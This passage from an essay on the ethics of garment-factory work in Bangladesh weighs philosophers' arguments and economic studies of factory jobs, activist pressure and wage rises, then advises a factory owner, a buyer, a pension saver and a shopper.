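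Berkey objects that they overlook the people who did not get the jobs. He imagines a company that receives 10,000 applications for 500 sweatshop jobs. The 9,500 rejected applicants are worse off than the 500 workers it exploits, and their presence helps the company keep wages low. Berkey concludes that the company wrongs all 10,000 and may owe them all remedies. If it made an unfair extra profit of $500 from each worker, the total would be $250,000, or only $25 for each applicant if shared equally.

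Berkey is probably right that the people who were turned away have a complaint. But they did not spend years taking orders from the managers, and none of them had to enter Rana Plaza. So Malmqvist and Szigeti can still say that the company owes the people it hired an apology and a more equal relationship.

### Evidence on the jobs

Experiments can help show whether factory jobs are better than the alternatives. The economists Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon worked with five firms in Ethiopia that had more applicants than jobs, including a shoe factory, a drinks bottler and a garment factory. They used a lottery to give nearly 1,000 applicants, most of them young women, either a job offer, $300 with some business training, or nothing.

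After about a year, the people with job offers were earning no more than the people who had received nothing. They worked longer hours for lower hourly pay. About a third of those who took the jobs left within a month, and 77 per cent left within the year. Each month of factory work raised the chance of a serious health problem by about one percentage point. The people who received $300 earned 33 per cent more than those who received nothing. After five years, the differences between the groups, including the harm to health, had almost entirely disappeared.

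These results weaken the claim that such jobs rescue people from something far worse. They do not refute Zwolinski, since the workers still chose to apply, and many seem to have used the factory as a stopgap while they looked for something better. Results from five Ethiopian firms may also not apply to Bangladesh. Rachel Heath and Mushfiq Mobarak surveyed about 1,400 households in 60 Bangladeshi villages and compared girls who grew up near garment factories with their brothers and with girls who lived further away. Girls near the factories stayed at school longer, and their chance of marrying in any given year was 28 per cent lower. These benefits are large and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the wages, though the study was not a randomised trial.

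### Evidence on leaving and on pressing for change

Some companies left Bangladesh. Disney, for example, told its licensees in March 2013, after the Tazreen fire, to stop making goods there. This was easy for Disney because very little of its merchandise came from Bangladesh, but if every brand had done the same, millions of people would have lost their jobs.

The best-known study of pressing for change concerns Indonesia in the 1990s, when activists campaigned against the factories that supplied Nike, Adidas and Reebok. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse used annual government factory surveys from 1990 to 1996. They compared wage growth in foreign-owned and exporting factories in the targeted industries and districts with wage growth elsewhere, before and after the campaigns began. In an early version, they estimated that the campaigns and a higher legal minimum wage together raised real wages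 for unskilled workers at the targeted factories by about 50 per cent. The higher minimum wage reduced unskilled employment across manufacturing. The campaigns had no significant effect on employment, although profits and investment fell and smaller factories became more likely to close.

Pressure raised pay without the job losses that defenders of sweatshops predict, at least while Indonesia's economy was growing fast. Some workers at the factories that closed will have lost out, even if other factories hired as many people.

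After Rana Plaza, the Bangladeshi government raised the minimum wage for garment workers by 77 per cent, and foreign buyers watched factories much more closely. Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath used six rounds of a national labour survey to compare garment workers with workers in other industries before and after the collapse. They estimated that garment wages rose by about 10 per cent relative to wages in other industries and that working conditions improved considerably. Their method can't separate the effects of the wage law and the inspections, which came at about the same time.

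Laura Boudreau isolated the effect of pressure from buyers in an experiment with 84 garment factories in Bangladesh. A group of multinational buyers enforced a legal requirement for safety committees of workers and managers, starting with a randomly chosen half of the factories. The committees worked better and safety improved slightly, with no loss of wages, jobs or productivity. But badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

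Mark Anner, who studies labour in global supply chains, found that despite the scrutiny, the price foreign companies paid Bangladeshi factories for cotton trousers fell by 13 per cent in the five years after the collapse. Factories were therefore paying for repairs and higher wages while receiving lower prices. The industry still grew. It employed about four million people in 2013 and employs more than four million now, and The Straits Times' *Bangladesh garment-makers threaten to quit wage talks* (2026) puts its yearly exports at about $38 billion, up from a little over $21 billion in 2013.

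### What the four should do

The owner should tell the court what he knew and compensate the families, without waiting for a verdict that has already taken more than thirteen years. If the charges are true, he owes more with each hearing he spends denying them.

The buyer should stay and use his position. In November 2026, after weeks of protests, a wage board raised the minimum for garment workers from 12,500 taka a month to 17,000, about $138. According to The Express Tribune's *Bangladesh raises minimum wage by 36%* (2026), this was the smallest percentage rise since the first minimum wage in 1986. At the current inflation rate of about 8 per cent, prices would have risen by 26 per cent in the three years since the last increase, so the real gain would be about 8 per cent.

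By the end of the negotiations, workers were asking for 18,000 taka. ABC News' *Bangladesh raises minimum wage for garment workers after weeks of protests* (2026) describes a 4–2 vote in which the minority supported their figure. The disputed 1,000 taka was worth about $8 a month. Paying it to all four million workers would have cost about $390 million a year, or roughly 1 per cent of the industry's exports. A buyer can't raise the national minimum alone, but by paying 1 per cent more he can enable his own suppliers to pay the difference, and he can check that they do. He would struggle to argue that so small an increase would drive his firm out of the country.

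*Fashion brands urged to back Bangladesh workers* (Lawler 2026) reports that the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour activists, was asking every brand that buys from Bangladesh to support the protesting workers. The buyer could also press his firm to renew the safety agreement and to keep its orders in place when wages rise. If his managers always refuse and he has no allies, he is in the position of Luban's officials with no room for manoeuvre and should look for another job.

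The saver would achieve little by moving her pension, because somebody else would buy the shares. She would do better to ask other members to join her in writing to the fund's managers. In May 2013, more than a hundred institutional investors urged clothing companies to join the accord, and companies have more reason to respond to such investors than to her.

The shopper has no good reason to avoid everything made in Bangladesh. The evidence from Indonesia and Bangladesh suggests that workers gain more when buyers stay and face pressure, and a general boycott would also hurt the factories that had paid for their repairs. She can choose brands that signed the accord, complain to those that didn't, and give some money to a group that supports garment workers. If Bangladeshi unions called for a boycott of one company, she should take the request seriously, since the lost orders would hurt their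 own members.
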